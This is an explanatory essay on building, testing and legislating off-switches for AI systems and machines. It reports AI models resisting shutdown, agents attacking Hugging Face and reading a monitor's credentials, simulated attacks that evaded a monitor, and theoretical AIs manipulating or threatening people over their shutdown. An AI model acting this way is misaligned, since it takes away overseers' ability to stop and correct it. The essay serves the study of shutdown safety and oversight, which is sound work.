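Without caution, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose a hospital has come to depend on the system, so that letting it continue is worth −20 but stopping it is worth −100. A vigilant person would leave it running, and the system would never have to disobey. Caution corresponds to the third premise of the switch-off argument, that the machine is safe without power.

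Together, the conditions guarantee that the system does no harm on average. Whenever the person lets it continue, continuing is at least as good as shutting down, and otherwise it shuts down. The result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which the caution condition ensures is worth at least zero.

Carey and Everitt's model also covers a person who pulls the plug, whatever the system has decided. Reliable access to the plug can replace the system's obedience, but it does not help if the person has been misled or the shutdown itself does harm. The conditions still allow some manipulation. The researchers note that a system could cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power, provided the total effect was good. The conditions also require constant supervision, which may not be practical.

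### Patience and shutdown

Solving the shutdown problem may require giving up something that makes a system useful. Thornley considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. He proves that, under certain conditions, an agent patient enough to be useful will make sacrifices now to prevent or cause a press later. A more patient agent will make larger sacrifices.

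Suppose that preventing a press ten steps from now would gain an agent 50 points then. An agent that halves the value of a reward for every step of delay values those points at about 0.05 today, so it will do very little to prevent the press. An agent that takes off only 1 percent per step values them at about 45. The second agent is much better at long projects, and for the same reason it will give up much more to keep its button from being pressed.

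The proofs require, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences and predicts its later choices when deciding what to do now. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) agrees that many agents meeting such conditions seem to favour preventing shutdown, but questions whether this supports any conclusion about catastrophe. Thornley treats the theorems as a guide for engineers, because an agent that reliably leaves its shutdown button alone must break at least one of the conditions. He found no condition that was clearly both feasible and helpful to break.

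### AI that seeks its own shutdown

Russell's argument covers "more or less any definite objective", but one exception is the objective of shutting down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes giving an AI that goal. The AI would do useful work as long as developers kept the off-switch out of its reach. If it became able to escape their control, it would use that ability to turn itself off, so the goal would act as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

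In Conitzer's design, the AI's main goal is to shut itself down, and it does useful work only if it can't. It runs inside two sandboxes, one within the other, with an off-switch between them. Developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can, but the inner one only strong enough that any AI able to break out of it would worry them. They can also add off-switches that an AI could reach only with particular abilities, such as a website that shuts the AI down the moment anyone visits it. An AI that gained free access to the internet, or learned to manipulate people into doing things for it, could then shut itself down at once.

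The main objection to a system that seeks shutdown comes from Soares and colleagues' third requirement. If the system cannot reach the switch, it has a reason to get people to press it, and threatening or harming them might work. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the problem is not so serious, because an AI with access to its own off-button will push it. This answers the objection for an AI that has already escaped, but is less reassuring for one still confined, which has to be kept from the switch if it is to do any work. Conitzer answers that if a confined AI can manipulate people, the inner sandbox is too strong, and developers should have provided an easier way out. He concedes that they may not always judge this correctly.

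His attempt at a proof shows how much the design depends on. It assumes that:

- any AI capable of something dangerous could already have escaped the inner sandbox at a lower level of ability;
- developers will test an AI at that lower level before they build a stronger one;
- that AI will in fact press the button immediately;
- people will then stop building stronger ones.

Competition makes the last assumption doubtful. A company whose AI keeps switching itself off has an incentive to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. The proposal also does not protect people who have come to depend on the AI. If the AI works for years and then finds a way out, they lose it without warning. Conitzer offers the idea as one safeguard to combine with others.

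### Self-preservation or confused instructions?

Tests since 2025 have found that some AI models interfere with attempts to shut them down. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites such findings by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish.

This behaviour has two competing explanations. One is self-preservation of the kind Russell described, in which a model avoids shutdown because it could not otherwise reach its goal. The other is that the model had conflicting instructions, to finish a task and to allow a shutdown, and prioritised the wrong one. Schlatter and colleagues' title, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, links the behaviour to unfinished work, which fits both explanations. Conitzer describes how the second could arise if training has taught a model to complete every objective. The model may then delay shutting down until it has finished, even when its instructions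 make shutdown the main goal.

The explanations are hard to separate, because the robot in Russell's example also resists shutdown only so that it can fetch the coffee. Clearly instructing the model that shutdown takes priority over the task helps to tell them apart. A model that had misunderstood should then stop. If a model kept resisting, especially if it hid what it was doing, self-preservation would be the more likely explanation.

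What models write about themselves is weaker evidence. Thornley notes that language models sometimes express a desire to avoid shutdown, but they learn from human writing, which is full of such statements. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are not a clear example either, because METR concluded they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

Models also do not inevitably resist shutdown. *The Veto Variable* describes the researcher Paul Christiano's argument that training can plausibly make deference stable by rewarding a model for deferring and penalising it for avoiding shutdown. That would fit the finding that only some models interfere, although it does not show that their training explains the difference.

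For the operator, the fifth premise fails under either explanation, because the model interfered with the attempt to stop it, but the remedy may differ. Clearer instructions and better training might correct a misunderstanding. If a model persistently avoids shutdown, however, people need a way to stop it that does not depend on its cooperation, such as independent hardware.

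## How a reliable off-switch is built and tested

Independent hardware can fail too, and the fault may go unnoticed for years if the off-switch isn't used. Engineers have therefore developed design rules that each prevent a particular failure. They also calculate how often a switch is likely to fail, and test it to keep that rate low.

### The design rules

A stop should trigger when it loses its own power or signal. In a typical emergency stop circuit, a small current flows through the button and holds closed a relay that lets power through to the machine. Pressing the button interrupts the current and stops the machine, and so does a cut wire, a loose plug or a dead power supply. If the button had to send a current to stop the machine, a broken wire would go unnoticed until someone pressed the button and nothing happened. The automatic air brakes on trains follow the same rule, although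 a slow leak can defeat them.

The stop should also be separate from the system it stops. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of university teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of a storage tank that overflows if its control system wrongly opens the filling valve. The protective system has its own level sensor, logic unit and shutdown valve. If the two systems shared a sensor that stuck at "half full", the same fault would cause the overflow and prevent the stop. The locomotive in Ohio lacked this separation, so applying its ordinary brakes disabled its automatic stop.

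ISO 13850 is the emergency stop standard. Its 2006 edition, since replaced by a newer one, requires the emergency stop to override all other functions in every operating mode. The button must also force its contacts apart directly, so that a hard push can break a light weld like the one in the table saw's switch.

The button must also latch, staying down until someone resets it by hand at the same place. Without a latch, the machine could restart as soon as the person let go, perhaps to help a trapped colleague. Resetting the button must only permit a restart, which must take a separate command. Otherwise, someone resetting the button at one end of a production line could start the line while a colleague was reaching into the other end.

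An emergency stop does not make a machine safe to repair, because springs, raised loads, compressed air and capacitors may still hold energy. In the United States, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, rule 1910.147 of the federal workplace safety agency, covers servicing and maintenance. Under this rule, a push button does not count as isolating a machine. That takes a device that physically blocks the energy, such as a circuit breaker or a valve in a pipe. The worker has to follow a fixed order:

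1. Learn what kinds of energy the machine uses, how much there is, and how to control it.
2. Shut the machine down in an orderly way, so that the stop itself adds no danger.
3. Isolate the machine from its energy sources.
4. Put a lock on each isolating device, marked with the worker's identity.
5. Release, disconnect or restrain any stored energy.
6. Check that the machine really is isolated before starting work.

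If a device cannot take a lock, the worker hangs a warning tag on it, but according to the rule, tags "may evoke a false sense of security". Someone other than the person using the procedure must inspect it at least once a year.

OSHA exempts a machine with a cord and plug from its lockout rule if unplugging it controls the danger and the worker alone controls the plug, as is usually true of a table saw. For other machines, an employer can go without a written lockout procedure only if eight conditions are all met, including that the machine has a single, easily identified energy source and stores no dangerous energy. Cutting the power is enough to stop a runaway machine in much the same circumstances.

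### How often a switch fails when someone needs it

When a switch wrongly stops a machine, people notice at once. A relay that has stuck closed can go unnoticed until someone tests the switch or needs it. Engineers measure this danger by the average probability of failure on demand (PFD). For a single switch, or channel, it is approximately

PFD = λT/2

- λ is the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden.
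- T is the time between tests.

A switch with failure rate λ, tested every T hours, has a chance of about λT of failing between two tests. If it fails, it stays broken for half the interval on average before the next test, so its average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about λT/2. With λ = 10^−6 per hour and a yearly test (T = 8,760 hours), λT is 0.00876 and the PFD is about 0.0044, so the switch would fail in about one emergency in 230. The formula assumes that λ is constant and that every test finds every fault.

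IEC 61508, the general standard for safety equipment that relies on electronics, sorts such results into four safety integrity levels. itemis, a software company, lists the following limits for a stop that rarely has to act:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

By this measure, the single switch reaches level 2. For a function that acts often or continuously, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour, to under 10^−5 at level 1 and under 10^−8 at level 4.

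Testing the switch monthly would cut its probability of failure on demand (PFD) to about 0.0004, within the range for level 3. But the test has to cover the whole chain, from the sensor or button through the logic to the relay or valve that cuts the supply, because the PFDs of these parts roughly add up. If the sensor contributes 0.0005, the logic 0.0001 and the valve 0.0044, the total is 0.005, and even a perfect sensor would reduce it only to 0.0045. Lundteigen and Rausand add a term for anything whose loss would disable the whole chain, such as its power supply, but a stop that works when its own power fails does not need that term.

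With the same failure rate λ, one switch has a hidden failure on average once in 114 years, so its owner learns little from ten clean tests in a row. A company with a hundred such switches would find almost one failed switch a year, and could use its records to check whether the assumed λ is right.

### Two switches with the same weakness

A second channel helps greatly if either one can stop the machine and they fail independently. At time t after a test, the chance that both have failed is about (λt)², and the average over the whole interval is

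PFD = (λT)²/3

For the same λ and yearly test, this is about 0.00003, which is in the range for level 4.

However, one cause can disable both channels. The same damp may corrode both relays, or a technician may reassemble both valves incorrectly on the same afternoon. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and write β for the share of failures that arise in this way. The formula becomes

PFD = ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

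If β is 5 percent, the first term is about 0.00002 and the second, for common causes, is about 0.0002. The total falls back into the range for level 3, and common causes account for about 90 percent of it. A third channel of the same kind would hardly help, because it would leave the second term unchanged. The full formulas in IEC 61508, which *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) reproduces, also include repair time and faults that the system detects itself.

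The true share may be well above 5 percent. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues reviewed some 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations for *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015). They suggest values of β between 11 and 20 percent, depending on the equipment, where a standard handbook gave 5 to 7. For emergency and process shutdown valves, they found 279 hidden dangerous failures, 68 of them in common-cause events, and suggest a β of 12 percent. That would raise the PFD of the two-channel switch from 0.00024 to 0.00055. The installations differed widely, and some had no common-cause events for certain types of equipment, so these averages are only a rough guide to other installations.

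Designers can reduce β by using channels that work on different principles, such as a valve that closes the fuel line and a flap that blocks the air. Different people can also service the two channels on different days.

Repairs can add more to the PFD than hidden faults do. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the effect of a one-month repair on a two-channel system with the same λ and yearly test. If the technicians disconnect both channels while the machine keeps running, the repairs add about 0.0015 to the PFD, nearly 60 times as much as hidden independent failures. Keeping the healthy channel in service reduces this to about 0.00004, and stopping the machine during the repair removes it.

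### Stops that need no decision

Even a working stop button is useless if nobody presses it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. The danger was visible and anyone was allowed to press the marked stop button, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without doing so, and he died ten days later.

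A machine with a dead-man's control stops when the operator releases the control. On many lawnmowers, the blade turns only while the user holds a bar against the handle. This safeguard can fail if someone ties the bar down, or if a collapsed driver's foot keeps a pedal pressed. Railways therefore also use devices like the alerter on the Ohio locomotive, which requires the driver to respond at intervals.

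A watchdog timer restarts the computer or cuts the power if a program freezes. The timer is a separate circuit that counts down, and the program has to reset it before it reaches zero. But the part of the program that resets the timer may keep running after the rest has failed, so a good design resets it only after checking that the important tasks have finished.

A heartbeat is a regular signal between two machines. The receiver stops, or stops the sender, if too many signals in a row fail to arrive. Suppose a supervising computer sends a robot a signal every 10 seconds, and the robot stops when it misses the third in a row. If the connection breaks, the robot stops 20 to 30 seconds later. With a signal every 10 minutes, it would stop 20 to 30 minutes later. ClawForge, which offers controls for AI assistants, advises customers to match the interval to the response time they need and to decide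 beforehand what a machine should do when the signal is lost.

Tolerating a few missed signals prevents many false stops. If the network loses 1 percent of the signals at random, a robot that stops at the first missing signal would stop about 86 times a day, while one that waits for three missing in a row would stop about once in four months. Real networks tend to lose several signals together, so the improvement would be smaller.

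All these devices detect when a person, program or connection has stopped working, but not when a machine is working well at the wrong task. Knight Capital's order router did not freeze or lose its connection on the morning it ran out of control, so it would have reset a watchdog and sent its heartbeats on time. Stopping it automatically would have required a limit on its orders or positions. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes such a limit, which disables an AI agent after it has started a set number of times on the same record. The company presents it mainly as a way to avoid unnecessary charges.

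### False stops and voting

False stops cost production, and a sudden one can injure people, as when an escalator full of riders halts without warning. They also tempt staff to bypass the switch. Let C be the cost of a false stop, H the harm that a justified stop would prevent, and p the probability that the alarm is real. Stopping is better on average if

p > C / (C + H)

If a false stop costs $10,000 and a justified one prevents $1 million of harm, people should stop the machine whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 1 percent. If a false stop would cost as much as the accident it was meant to prevent, they should wait until the danger is more likely than not.

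Using several sensors can reduce false stops, depending on how many of them must agree. exida, a consultancy in functional safety, explains that engineers typically let either of two channels stop the machine to improve safety, and require both to agree to reduce false stops. Many plants use three sensors and stop when any two agree. The following comparison assumes that each sensor gives one false alarm in ten years, that staff repair it within a day, and that 5 percent of all failures have a common cause:

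| What stops the machine | Probability of failure on demand | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| A single sensor | 0.0044 | One in 10 years |
| Either of two | 0.00024 | One in about 5 years |
| Both of two | 0.0085 | One in about 200 years |
| Any two of three | 0.00029 | One in about 200 years |

Requiring two of three sensors to agree before the machine stops is almost as safe as letting either of two sensors stop it, and causes about one fortieth as many false stops. Nearly all the remaining false stops come from common causes, which make more than one sensor fail at once. If the sensors failed independently, the three-sensor system would stop the machine falsely about once in 6,000 years.

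### Stopping in stages

Some machines have to finish or hand over a task before they lose power. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference with more than 100 participants, says that AI systems can be difficult to shut down partly because critical tasks such as driving have to pass to a specialised system that limits the risk. An AI system's parts may also be spread over many places. The agenda treats building reliable off-switches for such systems as an unsolved engineering problem.

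A driverless lorry whose main driving software has become unreliable might stop as follows:

1. The main software has 5 seconds to start slowing down.
2. A simpler controller with its own sensors and battery takes over the steering and brakes within 1 second.
3. This controller has 40 seconds to pull onto the hard shoulder and stop.
4. The parking brake comes on, and the motor loses power.

A timer outside the lorry's main software enforces the time limits. If the lorry does not slow down in time, a simpler controller takes over. If that controller has not stopped the lorry after 40 seconds, the timer cuts the motor's power, and spring-applied brakes stop the lorry wherever it is. Each fallback needs fewer working parts than the one before, and the last needs only a timer and springs.

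If those brakes take 6 seconds, the longest possible stop lasts 5 + 1 + 40 + 6 = 52 seconds. Adding a stage makes an ordinary stop gentler but lengthens this worst case, which must still be shorter than the time to harm. If the lorry is heading for a queue of cars 10 seconds away, the timer should skip to the emergency brakes.

An AI agent can also stop in stages. It could refuse new tasks, complete or undo its current step, and pass urgent work to a person before its operator ends the program. But an agent that resists shutdown could use this time to copy files or hide passwords. If the operator suspects this, cutting off the agent's credentials and network access first is safer, even if it leaves some work unfinished. MuleSoft, which sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, sensibly advises customers to decide what a soft and a hard stop mean for each critical agent before they need either.

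### What carries over to AI agents

The same design rules apply to AI agents with few changes. An agent's credentials can expire every few minutes unless a supervising program renews them, so an agent that loses contact with the program also loses its access. The monitor must be out of the agent's reach, which was not the case at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents read a monitor's credentials.

A stop also has to latch, because data-centre software restarts programs automatically. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), deleting an agent's sandbox in Nvidia's OpenShell software prevents a frozen agent from resuming. The agent's credentials can also remain after a stop, like the stored energy in a stopped machine. The paper describes revoking an agent's authority in a way that cancels every credential derived from that authority, including those of any agents it has started, though this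 would not cancel a stolen key.

The failure formulas apply much less well to an agent that can get around its monitor, because they describe parts that break at random. A worn relay is no more likely to stick when someone is about to press the button. An agent that has found a way around its monitor can use it every time, so the probability of failure may jump from almost zero to almost one even though no part has broken. Ordinary software errors do not fit the formulas either. As itemis notes, the figures for the safety levels cover only random hardware failures, and IEC 61508 deals with mistakes in software and specifications through requirements on how developers work.

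Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its automatic monitor, ten times each. The monitor never caught half of them, and caught only eight every time. If each run had had a 50% chance of catching each attack, fewer than one in a thousand attacks would have escaped all ten runs. The monitor's failures were therefore mostly systematic, and an eleventh run or a second copy of the monitor would have helped little. In safety engineering terms, β, the share of failures that redundant copies have in common, is close to 1.

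As with valves, a second monitor built on a different principle may catch some of what the first one misses. The best substitute for a failure rate is probably to have skilled people try to defeat the system. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which have since been fixed. This kind of test does not show how many weaknesses remain.

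### Tests and drills of AI off-switches

Few tests of AI off-switches are public. One of the most detailed is *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025), which studied whether a website's owner can stop a harmful agent by placing a message on a page it reads. The researchers gave agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting personal data or scanning a site for weaknesses. The message was on the second page each agent visited, so every agent that had not already refused its task received it.

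The two most effective kinds of message stopped the agents immediately in 46 and 47 percent of such runs on average. The best combination of message, agent and model reached 98 percent. Averaged over all the messages, the rate was 46 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 9 percent for Google's Gemma 4. With the model Grok 4.3, telling the agent in advance to ignore such messages cut one message's success rate from 71 to 31 percent.

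The messages also stopped harmless agents. GPT-5.2 completed 79 percent of 250 legitimate tasks without any message, but only 22 percent with one of the two most effective messages and less than 1 percent with the other. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once and tested harmless tasks on only one model, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Like Summer Yue's messages to her email agent, these messages are not a cut-off. A website owner may have no other way to stop an agent, but whoever runs the agent has better options.

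Published evidence on those options is thinner:

- Fortune (2026) describes a demonstration in which ServiceNow used its kill switch on stage after a simulated alert. A company's own demonstration shows that the switch can work once, under conditions the company chose.
- MuleSoft says that its switch can stop anything from a single request to all of a customer's agents, and can restore an agent exactly as it was, so that a false stop costs only seconds. That would make it reasonable to act on weak suspicions, but the company published no test results with the claim. Restoring an agent also does not restore an order that a customer lost while it was off.
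- QGTM's *Kill-Switch Fire Drill* (2026) reports a drill of an automated trading system's off-switch, which first halves the size of new positions, then blocks them, and finally blocks all trades. All 19 software tests passed in 0.87 seconds. That is the time the tests took to run, not the time needed to stop live trading.

None of these gives a measured time from the order to stop until a working agent's last action. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is only a target for its staff. *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (2026), an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, says companies confirm they have a kill switch but never time it. The post offers no data, though the lack of published times is consistent with its claim. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes recording when someone orders the stop and when the agent actually stops, and measuring the interval.

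Many systems may have no stop to test. Perez used two AI models to classify reports of harm involving AI, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he analysed. Where an agent or physical machine could have been stopped but was not, the technical means to stop it were usually missing. But the database he used collects cases in which something went wrong, so it probably leaves out many in which someone stopped the system in time.

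A useful drill would stop a realistic agent mid-task and check that all its copies, helper agents and pending commands stop too, and that nothing restarts by itself. Some runs should use an agent instructed to resist. If n independent trials all succeed, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate under the same conditions is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 percent therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure. That many trials would wear out a large valve, but a software team could run them overnight. The result would apply only to the agents and methods of resistance tested, so the team would have to repeat the trials whenever the model changed.

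## Who must provide an off-switch, and who may order its use

In most of the AI incidents Perez analysed, there was no off-switch. Legislators can require companies to build one, but that does not settle who may order its use. A factory worker can press an emergency stop without asking permission. An official who wants to cut off someone else's data centre needs legal authority, and it is often unclear whether anyone has it.

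### Emergency stops in EU machinery law

Factory machines have the most detailed rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Its Annex III lists the safety requirements that a manufacturer must meet before selling a machine.

Point 1.2.4.3 requires at least one emergency stop device that people can see clearly and reach quickly. The device must stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating further risks. Where necessary, it must also start a protective movement, such as opening the rollers that have caught someone's hand. Like the ISO standard for emergency stops, the regulation requires the device to latch and to work in every operating mode. Hand-held machines are exempt, as are machines that an emergency stop would not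 make safer, for instance because it would not stop them any sooner.

Point 1.2.6 makes the third premise of the switch-off argument, that a machine is safe without power, a legal requirement. Losing the power supply or the network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, and neither must a fluctuation or the supply's return. In particular:

- The machine must not start unexpectedly.
- If someone has already given a stop command, the machine must still be able to stop.
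- No moving part, and nothing the machine is holding, may fall or fly off.
- Protective devices must keep working or trigger a stop.

The 2006 directive had a similar rule for power failures, and the new regulation adds network failures. Makers of scrapyard cranes therefore have to keep the electromagnet from dropping its load in a power cut, perhaps with a backup battery. Makers of walking robots have to prevent dangerous falls, although ISO hasn't finished the standard on how to do this.

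The regulation also covers machines that learn. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include dangers that may arise later as the machine's behaviour develops in the way the manufacturer intended. But the regulation does not apply to trains, ships, aircraft or information technology equipment, so it covers neither a locomotive like the one at Nantes nor the servers in a data centre.

### Duties for AI systems and weapons

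Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The systems that the Act classifies as high-risk include those that screen job applicants or help to run critical infrastructure. The requirement was due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028.

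The Act does not define a safe state. For a program that controls the valves in a waterworks, a safe state might mean leaving every valve where it is, closing them all, or handing control to a person, depending on the waterworks.

Power alone does not make a general-purpose model high-risk under the Act. Providers of the most capable models have other duties under Article 55, such as reducing risks, keeping the model secure and reporting serious incidents. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, points out that these duties do not include a "red button".

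California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required an off-switch for AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and all modified versions of it under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which California adopted a year later, does not require a shutdown capability.

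The US Department of Defense sets rules for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions. A weapon must also complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from its operator. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses communications must not select new targets by itself.

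| Rule | Required speed of the stop | Continuing effects |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | As quickly as possible | Covers loads and parts that could fall or fly off, but has no rule on commands already sent |
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | No limit | Only whatever "a safe state" implies |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Promptly | Developers had to consider disruption to critical infrastructure; copies outside their control were not covered |
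| Directive 3000.09 | No limit for deactivation | A general aim of limiting the consequences of failures |

None of these rules gives a time in seconds or hours. Machine builders can manage without one because they can use ISO 13855 to calculate a safe distance from a machine's stopping time. AI developers have no equivalent standard, so "promptly" could mean seconds or days. In July 2026 OpenAI took ten days from stopping the first runs to shutting down the last version of the model involved, and lawyers could disagree about whether that was prompt.

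The rules for AI also do little about effects that continue after a system is stopped. An AI system that screens job applicants may halt properly while hundreds of its rejections are still on their way to applicants. By contrast, EU rules on trading software require a firm to be able to cancel its unexecuted orders. A similar rule for AI agents could require the operator to cancel pending actions, and could set a maximum time between the order to stop and the agent's last action.

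### Texas can disconnect data centres to protect its grid

Texas has one of the clearest legal powers to cut off a data centre, but its purpose is to protect the electricity grid. Under the state's Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025, customers that draw 75 megawatts or more must install shut-off equipment as a condition of connecting to the grid, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Utilities may disconnect them during a firm load shed, when a grid operator deliberately cuts off customers to prevent a wider collapse. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the rule covers only connections made after 31 December 2025 and exempts critical industrial sites and natural gas facilities.

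SB 6 also has rules for data centres that share a grid connection with a power station. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) describes how the Public Utility Commission of Texas first applied them to a contested case. The companies wanted to connect a 260-megawatt AI data centre, developed in partnership with Google, to a 265.5-megawatt wind farm that already had another data centre attached. On 24 July 2026 the commission approved the plan on condition that the new data centre disconnects from the grid, without compensation, within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction from the grid operator, ERCOT.

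The companies objected that the two data centres together would have to give up 525.5 megawatts, about twice what the wind farm can produce. The commission replied that if only one data centre disconnected, the other would use the wind power and none of it would reach the grid. The companies also argued that a 30-minute shutdown could damage servers and lose data. The commission treated this as a commercial risk the companies had accepted in return for a faster connection, but told ERCOT to give an hour's notice when practicable.

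The Texas case shows that a government can require a large AI data centre to be ready to disconnect within half an hour, even if its owner says this may break equipment. But the law gives no one the power to disconnect a data centre because of what its computers are doing.

A data centre that has disconnected from the grid may also keep running on its own power. Gas turbines with a total capacity of 933 megawatts are under construction at the Texas site, separate from the grid. White & Case suggest that the 30-minute rule could encourage companies to install long-lasting energy storage or build private grids. A rule written to protect the public grid could therefore make data centres harder to cut off in an AI emergency.

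### Britain's rejected shutdown power

In Britain, members of both houses of Parliament have proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have added an explicit power to shut down data centres, meant for AI emergencies. As introduced in November 2025, the Bill already let ministers order the organisations it regulates to take specific steps against threats to national security, such as isolating a high-risk system.

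The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the first one, with support from Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members. Sobel (2026), in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, set three conditions for its use. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

1. the security or operation of an important computer network has been compromised;
2. an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys has caused this or contributed to it;
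3. the result is a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

As well as authorising shutdown orders, the amendment would have required data-centre operators to install the necessary equipment, maintain a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, operators could not have resumed work until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days, and affected operators could have asked the High Court to cancel the order or award compensation.

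Sobel's definition counted an AI system as "used or deployed" only if it was available to many people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a company's internal test, so the power might not have covered a similar test in a British data centre.

The amendment did not have the government's backing. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the Commons debated new clauses on 16 June. The power evidently did not get into the Bill, because the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed such a power again in the House of Lords in September, arguing that the government lacked clear statutory authority to order an emergency shutdown.

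The UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" on 11 September. A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). This objection applies to models that run abroad, but it doesn't rebut the case for a legal power to shut down a data centre in Britain.

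Ministers have since chosen to prepare for incidents without giving themselves the power to order a shutdown. On 12 October, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government would set up a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. A week later the government proposed its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring.

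MPs debated the revised Bill in late November. Miller explains in *Cyber security* that its AI clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. He complains that reporting near misses remains voluntary. His company, HelmGuard, monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but near misses can give useful warning, as they did at OpenAI weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

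In early December, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement under which people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also announces a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Neither the call nor the committee gives a minister the legal power to turn off a data centre.

### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

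Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US Congress on 23 July 2026. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their own models. It would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown, but would not give the government a switch of its own.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would cover systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. It would apply only if the company offers the system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

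The secretary could issue an order if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring, or gained unauthorised access to its own weights. The secretary could also issue one if a system's unintended conduct caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, so a company might first have to block some users or disable one ability. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and later go to court, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company that only just met the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days.

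The company would have to carry out the order "as soon as practicable", which again sets no fixed deadline. It would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The attack on Hugging Face took less than two days, from the first disclosure of data to the agents' last step against the company. The secretary could act on information from other sources, but a government that waited for the company's report would often learn of an attack after it had ended.

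The bill might not have applied to that attack. Anadolu notes that the bill's emergency provisions are mostly for dangerous behaviour outside structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Sobel's amendment has a similar gap, which matters because developers test their newest and least understood models before releasing them.

*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, quotes a more general objection from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He considers it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to deal with an intrusion immediately, and more likely that it would misuse the power. He also warns that companies might do the minimum the law requires and stop competing on safety. His first point is persuasive about speed, since most of the delay in July came before anyone at OpenAI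 knew what was happening. It is a weaker argument against requiring companies to build a shutdown capability, because OpenAI had trouble finding every version of its model, and a company that had prepared for a complete shutdown would probably have found them sooner.

PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* still listed the bill as in committee at the end of August 2026. Both chambers of Congress must pass it and the president must sign it before it becomes law.

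### Older and broader powers

In an AI emergency, governments might also try to use powers designed for other purposes. For example, section 706 of the US Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war. It is unclear whether this power would cover a data centre, and an AI emergency might not involve a threat of war.

China's Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities, with the approval of the State Council (the country's cabinet), temporarily restrict network communications in a region to deal with a major security incident. Such a restriction could isolate an AI system's computers but would not by itself turn them off.

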